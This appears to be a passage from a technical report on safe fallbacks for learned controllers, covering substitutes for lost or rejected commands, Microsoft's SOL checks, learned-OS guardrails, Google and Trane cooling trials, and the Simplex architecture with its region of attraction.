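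On a real pendulum, controllers designed for misses coped much better than a standard one. Seidel, Maggio and Allgöwer (2026), in *A Controller Synthesis Framework for Weakly-Hard Control Systems*, ran each controller 100 times for about two minutes. They replaced each missed command with zero and set misses to the maximum allowed under a limit of seven in ten. A standard optimal controller kept the pendulum within about 11° of upright only 18% of the time, compared with 95% and 97% for the two new controllers. An older controller reached 96% without being designed for misses, so a gain can also tolerate them by chance.

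Seidel and colleagues found the task harder with hold, even though they allowed only three misses in five. The older controller's share fell to 82%. Their fixed controller for hold responded to tilt with a gain of 0.14, against 0.55 in the one for zero. The comparison isn't exact because the limits on misses differ, but hold again has the weaker gain, as with Schenato's −0.375 against −1.2. They also built a version that switches gains according to recent misses, responding more strongly the more deadlines it has just missed.

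A more elaborate substitute for a lost command is a plan sent in advance. In *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (2026), each message contains commands for the next several steps, and the actuator applies them in order while messages are missing. If the commands run out, the actuator holds the last one until a new message arrives.

### From lost commands to wrong outputs

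An actuator on a bad link can detect that a command is missing, but a safety switch depends on its monitor to detect a wrong output. As in the heating example, holding the last value also repeats any error the monitor has missed, and in an unstable system the damage grows. If the model in the scalar example sends +1.2 instead of −1.2 at the first step and the monitor accepts it, the deviation rises from 1 to 2.4. If the monitor then rejects the next two outputs, the deviation reaches 6.1 with hold and 3.5 with zero.

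Model errors also tend to persist. Suppose a monitor rejects only 1% of a model's outputs, but each rejection has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so a run of rejections lasts ten steps on average. With zero as the substitute and a = 1.2, each further step has probability 0.9 and multiplies the squared deviation by 1.44. Since 0.9 × 1.44 is about 1.3, the expected cost is infinite, even though the overall rejection rate of 1% is far below 1/a² ≈ 0.694. To keep the expected cost finite, the chance that one error follows another must be below 1/a², and a model's average error rate is a poor guide to that chance.

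Wakaiki (2024), in *Stabilization of Infinite-Dimensional Systems under Quantization and Packet Loss*, limits the total number of losses over time without assigning them probabilities, because an attacker who jams a link need not follow a random pattern. Under suitable conditions, the system converges to its target whether lost measurements are replaced with zero or with the last value received. The proof doesn't cover lost commands, but its assumption suits model errors better than treating each loss as random and independent. The limit is hard to justify, however, because nobody can promise in advance how often a model will fail in unfamiliar conditions.

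Those failures may also depend on the state of the plant. A model trained mostly on small tilts of a pendulum may well get worse as the tilt grows, whereas a wireless link would not. Suppose the scalar system's model was trained only on deviations up to 2. If the deviation starts at 1 and four outputs in a row are rejected and replaced with zero, it grows to 2.07, which is outside the training range, so the model is more likely to fail again. Schenato's formulas assume a constant loss rate, so they leave this feedback out. The deviation may eventually become too large for even a good backup controller to recover from.

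The last assumption is that a system at its target needs zero input, as in the scalar model. Many plants need a constant nonzero command instead. For example, a steam valve might have to stay 60% open to keep a tank of water at 80 °C in a 20 °C room. If "zero" means a closed valve, the tank cools whenever the switch acts. Schenato's variables measure distance from the target state and from the command that maintains it, so his zero corresponds to a 60% opening.

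Suppose each percentage point of valve opening normally adds 1 °C to the temperature at which the tank settles, and the water temperature moves 5% of the way there every minute. The table gives the temperature after ten minutes on each substitute. In the second case, extra cold water flows in, and the valve has to be 75% open to keep the tank at 80 °C. In the third, the tank is still warming up and has reached 70 °C with the valve fully open when the model fails. The last column applies Zacchia Lun's idea of a scaled command, measured from 60%, so the valve's distance from 60% shrinks by a tenth every minute.

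| Situation | Closed valve | Fixed 60% | Hold | Shrink towards 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running, valve at 60% | 56 °C | 80 °C | 80 °C | 80 °C |
| Extra cold water, valve at 75% | 56 °C | 75 °C | 80 °C | 78 °C |
| Warming up, valve at 100% | 50 °C | 74 °C | 90 °C | 83 °C |

Holding the last command works best when that command met a lasting need, as with the cold water, and worst when it was meant to be temporary. During warm-up, holding the valve position would bring the tank to the boil after about 18 minutes, so a hold time of a few minutes would be essential. The fixed 60% is never far off in these three cases, but someone has to know the figure and update it when conditions change permanently. Shrinking the command ranks first or second in all three cases, and during warm-up it keeps the water from going above about 85 °C.

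The closed valve gives the worst temperature in the first two cases and the coldest water in all three. It is still the right substitute if overheating could burst the tank and cold water would only spoil a batch. Schenato's cost function penalizes a deviation of five degrees upwards as much as one of five degrees downwards, so when one direction is much more dangerous, a designer has to choose the substitute by another criterion.

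## Microsoft's SOL: default predictions that expire

A switch can also use two substitutes in turn, holding the last value briefly and then sending a fixed one. One of the programs built on SOL works this way. SOL is a framework for learned programs that manage cloud servers, designed by researchers at Microsoft, Stanford and the University of Texas at Austin (Wang, Berger and colleagues, *SOL*, 2022).

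A cloud server runs virtual machines, which are simulated computers that customers rent, alongside small programs that manage the server. Wang and colleagues counted 77 of these programs in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. None learned on the server, and the researchers judged that 35% could benefit from doing so.

Some of these programs would have to predict what a customer's machine will do in the next 25 milliseconds. Asking a central service would take too long, so the model has to learn on the server from whatever that server is running. Because the model takes shape only in use, nobody can fully test it before release, and protective checks have to run alongside it.

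Management programs have lower priority than customers' work, so a busy server can pause them at any moment. Their outputs are therefore routinely late, and a prediction about the next second is useless if it arrives ten seconds later.

### How SOL checks and replaces predictions

SOL splits each program into two loops that run independently. The model loop collects data, trains the model and makes predictions. The actuator loop acts on the predictions, for instance by changing a processor's speed. The actuator loop needs less computing power, so it can often keep running when the server is too busy for learning.

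Developers write the checks and the safe actions for their own program, and SOL runs them:

1. The data check tests every reading, usually against a plausible range, and SOL discards those that fail. If too few good readings remain at the end of a learning period, SOL sends a default prediction, which is the developer's safe substitute.
2. Otherwise the model trains on the good readings and makes a prediction, which carries an expiry time.
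3. Every few periods, the accuracy check tests how well the model has been doing. While the model fails, SOL intercepts its predictions and sends default predictions instead.
4. The actuator loop acts on a fresh prediction as soon as one arrives. If none arrives within a set time, the loop takes a safe action without one.
5. The effect check looks at the server itself, whatever the state of the model. If customers' work is suffering or the program is wasting resources, SOL runs a corrective action and halts the actuator loop until the problem has passed.

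Developers also have to supply a clean-up command that stops the program and restores the server. Azure's operators can use it without knowing how the program works, even if the program has crashed.

The accuracy check measures the model's record, so it can't pick out a single bad prediction. It lets through a wrong prediction when the model's record is good, and blocks correct ones when the record is bad. SOL also lets a developer reject an individual prediction, for example when the model's confidence is low.

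Default predictions also expire, because some of them depend on recent data. The expiry time covers a case that the waiting limit in step 4 would miss. Suppose the server pauses both loops for ten seconds just after the model makes a prediction. When the actuator loop resumes, a prediction is already available, so the loop doesn't wait for a new one. Without the expiry time, it would act on information that is ten seconds old. The OPC Foundation's status code for held values doesn't prevent this problem either.

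A model that has been removed from control keeps learning and predicting in the background, and it regains control when it passes the accuracy check again. This rule requires evidence that the model has recovered, whereas the A330's rule required only that 1.2 seconds had passed.

### Overclocking: five seconds of holding, then a fixed value

Overclocking means running a processor faster than its normal, or nominal, speed. It can speed up a customer's work, but it uses much more power and wears out the hardware. It doesn't help when the work is waiting for a disk, because a faster processor doesn't shorten the wait.

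Wang and colleagues wrote a program that learns when overclocking helps. The program has no access to the work inside a customer's virtual machine, so it counts the instructions the processor completes per second. It treats a count that rises with the processor's speed as a sign that the customer benefits. It reads the processor's counters every tenth of a second, and once a second it updates its model and sets the speed for the next second. It follows the model 90% of the time and picks a speed at random the other 10%, so that it keeps learning.

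If the model's prediction is late, the actuator loop waits up to five seconds and leaves the processors at the last speed it set. If no fresh prediction arrives in that time, the loop sets them to nominal speed. In this report's terms, the program holds the last good value for up to five seconds, then switches to a fixed safe value. Wang and colleagues accept a few seconds of wasted power so that a short pause doesn't interrupt useful overclocking.

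When the model is inaccurate, SOL switches to nominal speed instead of holding the previous prediction. The accuracy check compares the benefit observed from overclocking with the benefit expected at nominal speed, and SOL makes the switch when the average difference over the last ten seconds falls below a threshold. Holding the previous prediction is reasonable when a new one is merely late, because the previous one was probably fine. If the model is inaccurate, the previous prediction is suspect too, and holding it would prolong the mistake.

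The end of the hold is also safer than on the A330, because the overclocking program then switches to a value that doesn't depend on any sensor reading.

Giving control back to the model is harder, because the accuracy check needs results from overclocking, and a program that stayed at nominal speed would never produce any. The program therefore keeps trying random speeds while SOL overrides the model. This does little harm, since a wrong guess only wastes some power for a second. Experimenting with an aircraft's elevators would be unacceptable, so a similar rule for returning control to a distrusted flight controller would need evidence from simulation or from comparing the model's unused outputs with those of the fallback.

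The program's effect check uses a different measurement, the share of processor cycles that do useful work:

α = (active cycles − stalled cycles) / total cycles

If the processor is active for 60% of its cycles and stalled for 50%, α is 0.1 and overclocking would achieve little. The program returns to nominal speed if the 90th percentile of α over the last 100 seconds is too low. After a long busy spell, α has to stay low for about 90 seconds before the check restores nominal speed, but ten seconds of renewed activity are enough to allow overclocking again. The check therefore suits long idle periods, and the five-second limit has to deal with shorter problems.

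### Why core lending gets only 100 milliseconds

The second program lends out processor cores that customers have paid for but aren't using. It is a new version of a program that Wang, Arya and colleagues described in *SmartHarvest*. Every 25 milliseconds it predicts the largest number of cores the customers' machines will need in the next 25, and it lends the rest to a special virtual machine. If no fresh prediction arrives within 100 milliseconds, it gives all the cores back.

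The wait is four learning periods for core lending and five for overclocking, but overclocking's periods are much longer, so its wait lasts 50 times as long. One reason for the difference is that the right answer changes faster for core lending, since a customer's machine can go from idle to busy within milliseconds.

The other reason is that a stale value affects different people in each program. If the overclocking program holds a high speed for too long, Microsoft pays for some extra electricity, but if the core-lending program keeps a core for too long, a customer's requests have to queue immediately. Both programs fall back on a fixed action, but a hold time that suits overclocking would be too long for core lending.

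The third program moves rarely used data from fast, expensive memory to slower, cheaper memory. When a prediction is late, it holds the data where it is, with no time limit. It relies instead on the effect check, which measures the share of memory accesses by customers' programs that go to slow memory. If that share exceeds 20%, the third program moves the 100 busiest blocks of data in slow memory back to fast memory, or as many of them as fit. A hold can be open-ended if the system measures the harm it does and can easily reverse it.

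This program's default prediction is also calculated, which makes it a conventional fallback. Normally the program keeps the blocks that account for 80% of accesses in fast memory. When the model seems unreliable, the program aims to cover 95%, using the latest scans of the memory at a coarser resolution. The expiry time matters because old scans would make this default wrong, whereas a default such as nominal speed doesn't go out of date.

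### What happened when the researchers broke things

Wang and colleagues tested the programs on one server by introducing faults and turning individual safeguards on and off. The table lists the main results. "Delay" means the response time that the slowest 1% of requests exceed.

| Program | Fault | Safeguard | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overclocking | 5% of instruction counts outside the possible range | Data check | 17% lower performance | No loss |
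| Overclocking | Model always picks the highest speed for disk-bound work | Accuracy check | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| Overclocking | Model stalls for 30 seconds just as the work ends | Waiting limit | 36% more power | 3% more power |
| Core lending | Model learns from periods when customers used every core | Data check | Up to 40% longer delay | Well under 10% longer |
| Core lending | Model stalls for 1 second as demand rises | Waiting limit | Up to 30% longer delay | Increase cut by up to a factor of 3 |
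| Memory | Work alternates between 150 seconds of activity and 80 of sleep | Accuracy and effect checks | Target met 66% of the time | Target met 90% of the time |

A 268% increase means the server used nearly four times as much power as it would have with a correct model. The extra power achieved nothing because the work was waiting for the disk. The same broken model did no harm to a key-value store (a kind of database) that always benefits from a higher speed. Whether a stuck output counts as an error therefore depends on the server's workload, so a check on the output alone could not distinguish the two cases.

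During the 30-second stall, the waiting limit cut the time the processors ran at high speed with nothing to do from 30 seconds to at most five.

The data fault in core lending is less obvious because every reading is accurate. If a customer has eight cores and uses all eight, the readings are the same whether the customer needed exactly eight or would have used twelve. Training on such periods makes the model predict too little demand, so the data check discards them. When the researchers broke the model so that it underestimated demand, the accuracy check reduced the effect on customers by up to a factor of four.

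The memory experiment shows why SOL has more than one layer. With only the effect check, the program recovered quickly from isolated mistakes but took minutes to recover when the model stayed inaccurate for several learning periods. The effect check acts only after the harm has started, and the program's next bad prediction undoes some of the repair. With the accuracy check added, SOL stopped using the model's predictions and avoided the long recovery.

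Learning also improved results when nothing was broken. Wang and colleagues report up to 41% better performance from the overclocking program, and 2.25 times less power than constant overclocking. The 41% must be relative to nominal speed, because constant overclocking was faster than the learned program on work that depended on the processor. On one test job, constant overclocking was 13% faster but used twice as much power. The memory program needed 51% to 64% less fast memory and up to 48% fewer of the scans that slow down customers' work. For core lending, the researchers relied on gains measured in the earlier study.

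The safeguards required little extra code. The original core-lending program had about 1,900 lines, and the SOL version, with the full set of checks, has 1,990.

### What the experiments leave out

The researchers chose both the faults and the checks, and most of the faults match a check closely. A range check will catch readings outside the range. If a broken counter reported half the true number of instructions, its readings would stay within the range, and the experiments don't show what would happen then. A model that always picks the highest speed is also easier to catch than one that picks high speeds slightly too often. The results are good evidence that the mechanism works once a check fires, but weaker evidence that the checks would catch the faults of a real data centre.

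The accuracy check also shares a weakness with the model, because both use instructions per second to measure what the customer wants. *SmartOClock* (Stojkovic, Misra and colleagues, 2024), a later Microsoft project on overclocking, warns against such indirect measures. It found that some services still respond fast enough when the processor is very busy, while others miss their targets when it is mostly idle. If the measure is misleading, the model can overclock for no benefit and still pass the check.

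The tests measured wasted power but not wear, and they did not push the processor beyond its rating. It could run at 2.6 GHz, but the researchers defined 1.5 GHz as nominal and 2.3 GHz as the highest speed. Stojkovic and colleagues estimate that real overclocking for half the time would age a processor by five years in less than a year. Returning to nominal speed stops further damage but does not undo any, so a five-second hold that is harmless once may be too long if it happens hundreds of times a day. SmartOClock instead gives each processor core a limited overclocking budget and refuses further requests when that budget runs out.

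All three programs had a safe default that was easy to name: run at normal speed, return the cores, or keep more data in fast memory. Each default restores roughly what the customer would have had without the program, with some loss of efficiency. A self-driving car on a motorway has no such default, and the A330 had none for its angle of attack.

Even normal speed is no longer a safe fallback once customers depend on overclocking. A customer who expects overclocking at busy times may rent fewer machines, and normal speed is then too slow at the daily peak. SmartOClock's fallback is to start more virtual machines. Because this can take a few minutes, it tries to predict when overclocking will become unavailable and starts them beforehand. In a test with the overclocking budget cut to 75%, 50% and 25%, the system missed its response-time target 5.0%, 6.1% and 7.2% of the time, respectively,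 when it added machines only after the budget had run out. Adding them early eliminated the misses.

### Guardrails for learned operating systems

Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, propose similar protection for the kernel, the core of an operating system. Each of their "guardrails" specifies a property that should hold and an action to take when it doesn't. The property can concern a model's inputs, its outputs or the behaviour of the whole system. The action can be to log the problem, replace the model with a conventional policy, retrain it, or slow or stop other tasks to free up resources.

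Saxena and colleagues criticise SOL for tying its checks to individual programs. If one learned program assigns processor time and another manages memory, together they may slow a customer's application even though each passes its own checks. The guardrails they propose could measure the application's delay directly, whichever program caused it. The guardrails are also meant to save developers work, because developers would only state a rule and software would turn it into a monitor.

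The example uses LinnOS, a model that predicts whether a storage drive will respond to a request quickly. If the model predicts a slow response, the system sends the request to another drive that holds a copy. The harmful error is predicting a fast response and getting a slow one. Once a second, the guardrail checks how often this happens, and if the rate exceeds 5%, it turns the model off and the system returns to its default policy. In the published run, the average delay fell after the guardrail turned the model off. The slides for the talk describe the experiments as preliminary.

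This guardrail limits the rate of errors, so it doesn't block individual wrong predictions. That is acceptable when an error delays one storage request by a fraction of a second. The example also has no condition for switching the model back on after switching it off.

Guardrails can interfere with each other. Saxena and colleagues warn that correcting one violation may cause another, so that the system swings back and forth between them. For example, one guardrail could move data into fast memory to reduce delays, triggering a second that moves the data out again to preserve free memory. Testing each guardrail separately would not reveal the problem, because each would be working as intended.

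### Evidence of deployment

There is little evidence that SOL itself went into service. *Improving cloud efficiency with online learning* (Wang, 2022), a doctoral thesis that covers SOL, concludes that programs built on SOL "can be safely deployed" alongside customers' work, but the thesis summary mentions no deployment. SmartOClock, which shares an author with SOL, was tested with real Microsoft services on 56 servers, but without the cluster-wide coordination in its full design. The SmartOClock paper does not cite SOL, and the system predicts power use mainly from the median of the previous week's measurements.

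Microsoft has deployed at least one other learned policy for managing servers. *ProtoRAIL* describes a system that decides how far to overbook processors, on the assumption that customers won't all need their full share at once. The paper reports deployments on the company's internal cloud and a reduction in risk by a factor of about 90 or more. These deployments show that learned resource management can be used outside the laboratory, but they don't test SOL's expiring defaults.

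Guardrails remain a research topic. *LDOS*, a SIGOPS article by the wider project behind them, lists monitors that run inside the kernel among the problems still to solve. It points out that a wrong decision deep in an operating system can be catastrophic and hard to detect, unlike a chatbot's mistake, which people can often recognise. The project is also working on verifying policies during training, which would reduce how many errors a monitor has to catch.

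*Machine Learning (ML) library in Linux kernel* (Dubeyko, 2026) presents a proof of concept for connecting learned models to the kernel. The proposal sent to kernel developers in February 2026 includes a rule for returning control to the model gradually. In "emergency mode" the kernel ignores the model. In "learning mode" it tries the model's advice on some operations, and in "collaboration mode" it does so on half of all operations. It relies on the model fully only if the results beat those of the human-written algorithm. If the advice gets worse, the kernel can drop back to learning mode. A few hours after the proposal appeared, Jonathan Corbet replied on the mailing list, asking for documentation and "a real user for this facility".

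## Google's data-centre cooling: returning to rule-based control

A plant that ran for years before getting a learned controller can fall back on its old conventional controls. Google's data centres are the best-known example. From 2016, neural networks that Google built with its sister company DeepMind recommended cooling settings, which operators entered by hand. The operators found this too laborious. Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that a new version controlled the cooling directly.

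The new system repeated four steps every five minutes:

1. It collected readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to the cloud.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. A program chose the combination that would use the least energy within a set of safety limits.
4. The data centre's local control system checked the choice against its own limits and carried it out.

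Over nine months, the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% to about 30%. The baseline was the plant's record before the learned system took over, so weather or other changes may account for part of the gain. Google had kept the system within a narrower range than the plant allowed, giving up some savings for safety.

### The eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms, which the table groups by what they contribute to a safety switch.

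| Mechanism | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Prevents a bad action by discarding those with low confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Prevents a bad action by checking it in the cloud and again on site |
| Continuous monitoring | Detects a breach of the safety limits |
| Constant communication between cloud and plant | Presumably detects a lost connection |
| Automatic failover to a "neutral state" | Replaces the learned controller after a breach |
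| Rules and heuristics as backup | Replace the learned controller when it leaves control |
| Human override | Lets operators replace the learned controller at any time |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents a sudden change during a failover |

Uncertainty estimation doesn't need a fallback value, because the program chooses from billions of possible actions. If it discards one, it takes the next best. The switch in the heating example had only one output to accept or reject, so it needed a fallback.

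The on-site check is useful because it doesn't depend on the cloud or the neural networks. But both checks only test an action against limits, so they can miss errors within those limits, like the 30 °C water in the heating example. Continuous monitoring can detect the consequences, though only after a limit has been broken.

The announcement doesn't define the neutral state, which could be a fixed safe value or the old rules. It also doesn't explain what the plant does when the on-site check rejects an action, or what conditions must be met before the learned system regains control. Google does not appear to have published how often the fallback took over, for how long, or how many of those cases were false alarms, so there seems to be no public record of how well the eight mechanisms worked.

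### Handing over without a jump

The standard method for smooth transfer is bumpless transfer, which Siemens' PCS 7 library includes. Google has not documented whether it uses this method, but it suits the controllers that many plants already have. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a survey of more than eleven thousand industrial controllers, in which 97% of those doing basic regulation used a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) algorithm. The example below uses the proportional-integral version, which leaves out the derivative term.

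Suppose such a controller sets the speed of the fans that blow cold air to the servers. Its output is

u = K e + I

where u is the fan speed in per cent, e is how far the air is above its target temperature, and K is a fixed gain. The integral term I is a running total that grows at every step in proportion to e. Once the air reaches its target, e is zero and I alone keeps the fans at the speed the room needs.

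While a learned model has control, the rule-based controller's integral term, I, goes out of date. It may still have the value from the last time the controller ran. If the controller continues calculating in the background, the result can be worse, because I keeps growing while the model holds the air warmer than the controller's target.

The remedy is to choose I at the moment of handover so that the first output equals the last accepted command:

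I = (last accepted command) − K e

Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes an industrial controller that does this calculation automatically. The course notebook *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer* does the calculation at every step, so the controller is always ready to take over.

Suppose the model has been keeping the air at 25 °C with the fans at 60%, and the old controller's target is 24 °C. K is 4, and every five minutes I grows by 4 for each degree of error. Each extra percentage point of fan speed lowers the temperature at which the air settles by 0.1 °C, so the fans need to run at 70% to reach 24 °C. The air temperature moves halfway to its settling point in five minutes. At the handover e is 1, so I must be 60 − 4 = 56 to keep the fans at 60%. The right half of the table shows what happens if I is still 85, left over from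 a hot afternoon.

| Minutes after handover | Fans, I set to 56 | Air | Fans, I left at 85 | Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 25.0 °C | 89% | 25.0 °C |
| 5 | 64% | 25.0 °C | 81% | 23.6 °C |
| 10 | 66% | 24.8 °C | 77% | 23.2 °C |
| 15 | 68% | 24.6 °C | 74% | 23.3 °C |
| 30 | 70% | 24.2 °C | 71% | 23.7 °C |

With the right starting value, the fans speed up gradually and the controller settles within half an hour. With the old value, the fans jump by 29 percentage points and overcool the room. A value of 40, left over from a cold night, would be more dangerous because the fans would drop to 44% and the air would warm to 25.8 °C in five minutes.

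Bumpless transfer can also be the wrong choice, because it starts from the model's last command. Suppose the model has wrongly cut the fans to 30%, every check has accepted this, and the air has reached 26 °C. With a bumpless transfer, the fans start at 30% and the air climbs to 27 °C before it begins to cool. Jumping to 70% would bring the air down to 25 °C in five minutes. Bumpless transfer is therefore better suited to an operator's decision to leave AI control, or to a lost connection, than to a failover caused by a bad command.

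### A trial in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives more detail on a later system of the same kind. Reinforcement learning trains a controller on the results of its actions, here the energy used. DeepMind, Google and Trane, a maker of building controls, tested the system at a university and at a site that combined shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

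At each site the learned controller ran the chiller plant, which cools the water used to cool the buildings. Every five minutes it chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. The fallback was the plant's existing set of rules, called the Sequence of Operations.

The program generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that satisfied 59 constraints on the settings themselves. Ten neural networks then predicted each candidate's energy use and its effect on 24 measured quantities that also had limits. The program added the standard deviation of the ten predictions to their average and discarded the candidate if the sum broke a limit. With a limit of 45 °F, for example, an average of 44.2 °F would pass if the standard deviation were 0.5 °F but not if it were 1 °F. The program usually chose the remaining candidate with the best energy score, and 5% of the time it tried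 a promising but less certain one.

This filter depends on the accuracy of the networks' predictions. Early versions often made predictions that depended on the state of the plant but not on the proposed action. Their average error was still low because the old rules had rarely varied their settings, so the training data contained few different actions. A filter built on such a network would treat all candidate actions almost identically. The researchers found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the change in the prediction with what cooling engineers expected.

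Control could return to the old rules in three ways:

- automatically, if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount;
- automatically, if no candidate action was left, because of a bug or conflicting constraints;
- manually, if either the researchers or Trane were uncomfortable with its recommendations.

After a manual shutdown, someone at Trane had to flip a switch to bring the learned controller back. A person decided when to do this, whereas Microsoft's SOL returns control when a model passes an accuracy check. Relying on a person's judgement is practical when a few hours' delay wastes only energy.

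The old rules and the learned controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers had tuned the old rules beforehand, which made them harder to beat. The analysis left out the first two hours after each change and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the lower figure for the university. Alternating the controllers provides better evidence than Google's comparison with past performance.

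Because control alternated daily, each site also made dozens of planned returns to the old rules, so a failure of the fallback would probably have been noticed. Luo and colleagues don't report how many returns were unplanned, but some were, since the team discovered certain data faults only after the system had "kicked out" the learned controller.

Some returns to rule-based control were effectively false alarms. The constraints sometimes conflicted, so no action could satisfy them all, and the team had to relax them with Trane's help. In one trial, the learned controller stayed within the limits on measured quantities most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. Both broke some limits that the team had set too tightly. The rule-based controller also took actions that the constraints forbade the learned controller to take, so it would not always have passed the monitor's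 checks, but operators trusted it as a fallback because of its record.

### Learned cooling in 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent trial took place in a Chinese data centre that hosts a large video-sharing website. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller entirely on past records and ran it for more than 2,000 hours during 2024. Compared with the existing PID controllers, it reduced the cooling units' energy use relative to the servers' by 14% to 21%. The researchers observed no breach of the temperature limits, which is encouraging, but a trial of that length could also pass without a breach if the true rate were about one a month.

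The data centre's operator first let the model control four of the eleven cooling units in a room, then six, then all of them. In the early stages, a bad output would have affected only part of the cooling while the PID controllers ran the rest.

The researchers also smoothed each command by averaging the model's latest output with the previous four. If the model produced a single 0% among outputs of 60%, the command would fall only to 48%, but it would stay there for 25 minutes. Averaging reduces the effect of an outlier without removing it, as with the A330's angle of attack.

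Outside Google, adoption of AI cooling is uneven. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) finds that its use in data centres is growing, but warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may not show what another site can achieve. Most liquid-cooling systems still run on fixed rules, according to a presentation by Naug, Guillen-Perez and colleagues (2025). In their simulations of a supercomputer's cooling, the best controller trained by reinforcement learning kept temperatures in the desired range 95.6% of the time.

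*LC-Opt* (2025), the paper behind that presentation, proposes a "shadow mode" before such a controller runs a real plant. The model receives live data and calculates commands, but the system only logs them and compares them with the existing controller's commands. This is a safe way to find obvious errors, but it can't show how the model would perform under conditions created by its own commands, because the existing controller is still running the plant.

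Another arrangement leaves the old controller in place permanently. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes learned systems that adjust the gains of a PID controller, which still handles moment-to-moment control. If the learned part stops, the PID controller can keep using its last gains. As with any fallback to a last-good value, those gains may be bad.

### Why the old controller is good enough

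Data-centre temperatures change slowly. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, a paper on a separate Google trial, Lazic, Lu and colleagues note that temperatures along the server racks respond to the controls more slowly than the temperature of the air leaving the cooling units. A wrong command may therefore do little harm before the next check, but the same delay slows recovery, so the on-site check of each command still matters.

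Some actions are also harder to undo than others. In the Trane trials, a constraint prevented chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours. If a model had just shut down a chiller that the building needed, returning to the old rules might not have helped immediately. The researchers left the number of running chillers to hand-written rules to make learning easier, but this also prevented the model from making the mistake that would have taken longest to correct.

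The old rule-based controller had already run the plant successfully, so engineers did not have to prove from scratch that it could take over as the fallback. A backup controller for a pendulum or an aircraft may take over too late to recover the system, so designers need to prove that recovery will still be possible when the switch happens.

The main drawback of falling back is the loss of energy savings. In one of the Chinese server rooms, the cooling units drew about 37 kW under PID control and 30 kW under the learned controller at a similar server load. An hour back on PID control would therefore use about 7 kWh more, or a little over 1% of what the servers used. In the Trane trials, the savings were smallest in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment was already running near its limit. Falling back would therefore lose the least energy on the days when a cooling failure would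 be most serious.

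## A pendulum and a rover: switching from a neural network to a conventional controller

Unlike the air in a data centre, a pendulum balanced upright can quickly lean too far for any fallback to bring it back upright. The Simplex architecture, designed in the 1990s, therefore switches controllers while recovery is still possible. It has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that chooses between them.

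### From software upgrades to neural networks

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described the design in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They wanted to help factories and defence systems whose owners were afraid to change working software. In one of their anecdotes, a plant never adopted a proven improvement because the last change to the control code had shut the process down.

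Simplex lets a single new controller run the plant as long as the plant stays within set bounds. Running several copies of a program and taking a majority vote doesn't make upgrades safe, because the old copies outvote an upgraded minority, while an upgraded majority can outvote the old copies even when the new version has a bug. To demonstrate Simplex, Sha and colleagues had a personal computer balance a pendulum and invited the audience to rewrite the controller, even with bugs, while it ran. They report that the changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

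In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) used a neural network as the new controller. In the original design, a controller that misbehaved stayed disabled until a person switched it back on. Phan and colleagues added a rule that automatically returned control to the network, and they retrained the network while the fallback was in control.

### Watching the state instead of the command

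In some tasks a monitor can check the answer itself. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of sorting a list. A fast, unverified program sorts the list, a checker checks whether the result is in order, and a slow, verified program takes over if the result is wrong or late.

Often no such test exists for a control command, because checking whether a motor voltage is right may require solving the control problem itself. Sha argues that the system can safely carry out a command of unknown quality if it leads to a state that the simple fallback controller can still handle. Under this rule, even a wrong command can count as valid, because the fallback can undo its effects later. The monitor's design depends only on what the fallback can do, so engineers can replace the network without redesigning the monitor.

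The check can be simple, as in Phan and colleagues' simulated rover. The fallback starts by braking as hard as possible. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover's stopping distance is v²/(2a), which is 0.2 m at its top speed of 0.8 m/s and a deceleration of 1.6 m/s². A safety distance of 0.2 m and a further 0.01 m for gaps between the sensors bring the total to 0.41 m. At top speed, the monitor rejects any command that would bring the rover closer than that to an obstacle by the next time step.

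Sha also sees the pattern in the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

### The region of attraction

A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it returns the system to its target. For the scalar system from the earlier lost-command example, this region is limited if the actuator has limited strength. The deviation again follows x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), but the command u must now lie between −1 and 1. The fallback sends −1.2x(k), which would cancel the deviation in one step, or the nearest allowed command if −1.2x(k) is out of range.

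From x = 3, the fallback sends −1 and the next deviation is 2.6. After that it falls to 2.12, 1.54, 0.85, 0.02 and zero. From x = 5.5, the same full-strength command leads to 5.6, and the deviation keeps growing. The edge is the point where full strength only just offsets the growth:

1.2x − 1 = x, so x = 5

The region of attraction therefore contains every deviation between −5 and 5.

Few systems allow such a direct calculation, so engineers look for a Lyapunov function, which the MIT course text *Underactuated Robotics* presents as a generalised form of energy. This function, V, assigns each state a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step while the controller runs. If V falls at every state where it is below some level, the system can't leave that set of states and must converge to the target. This proves that the whole set is inside the region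 of attraction, so engineers don't have to simulate every starting point.

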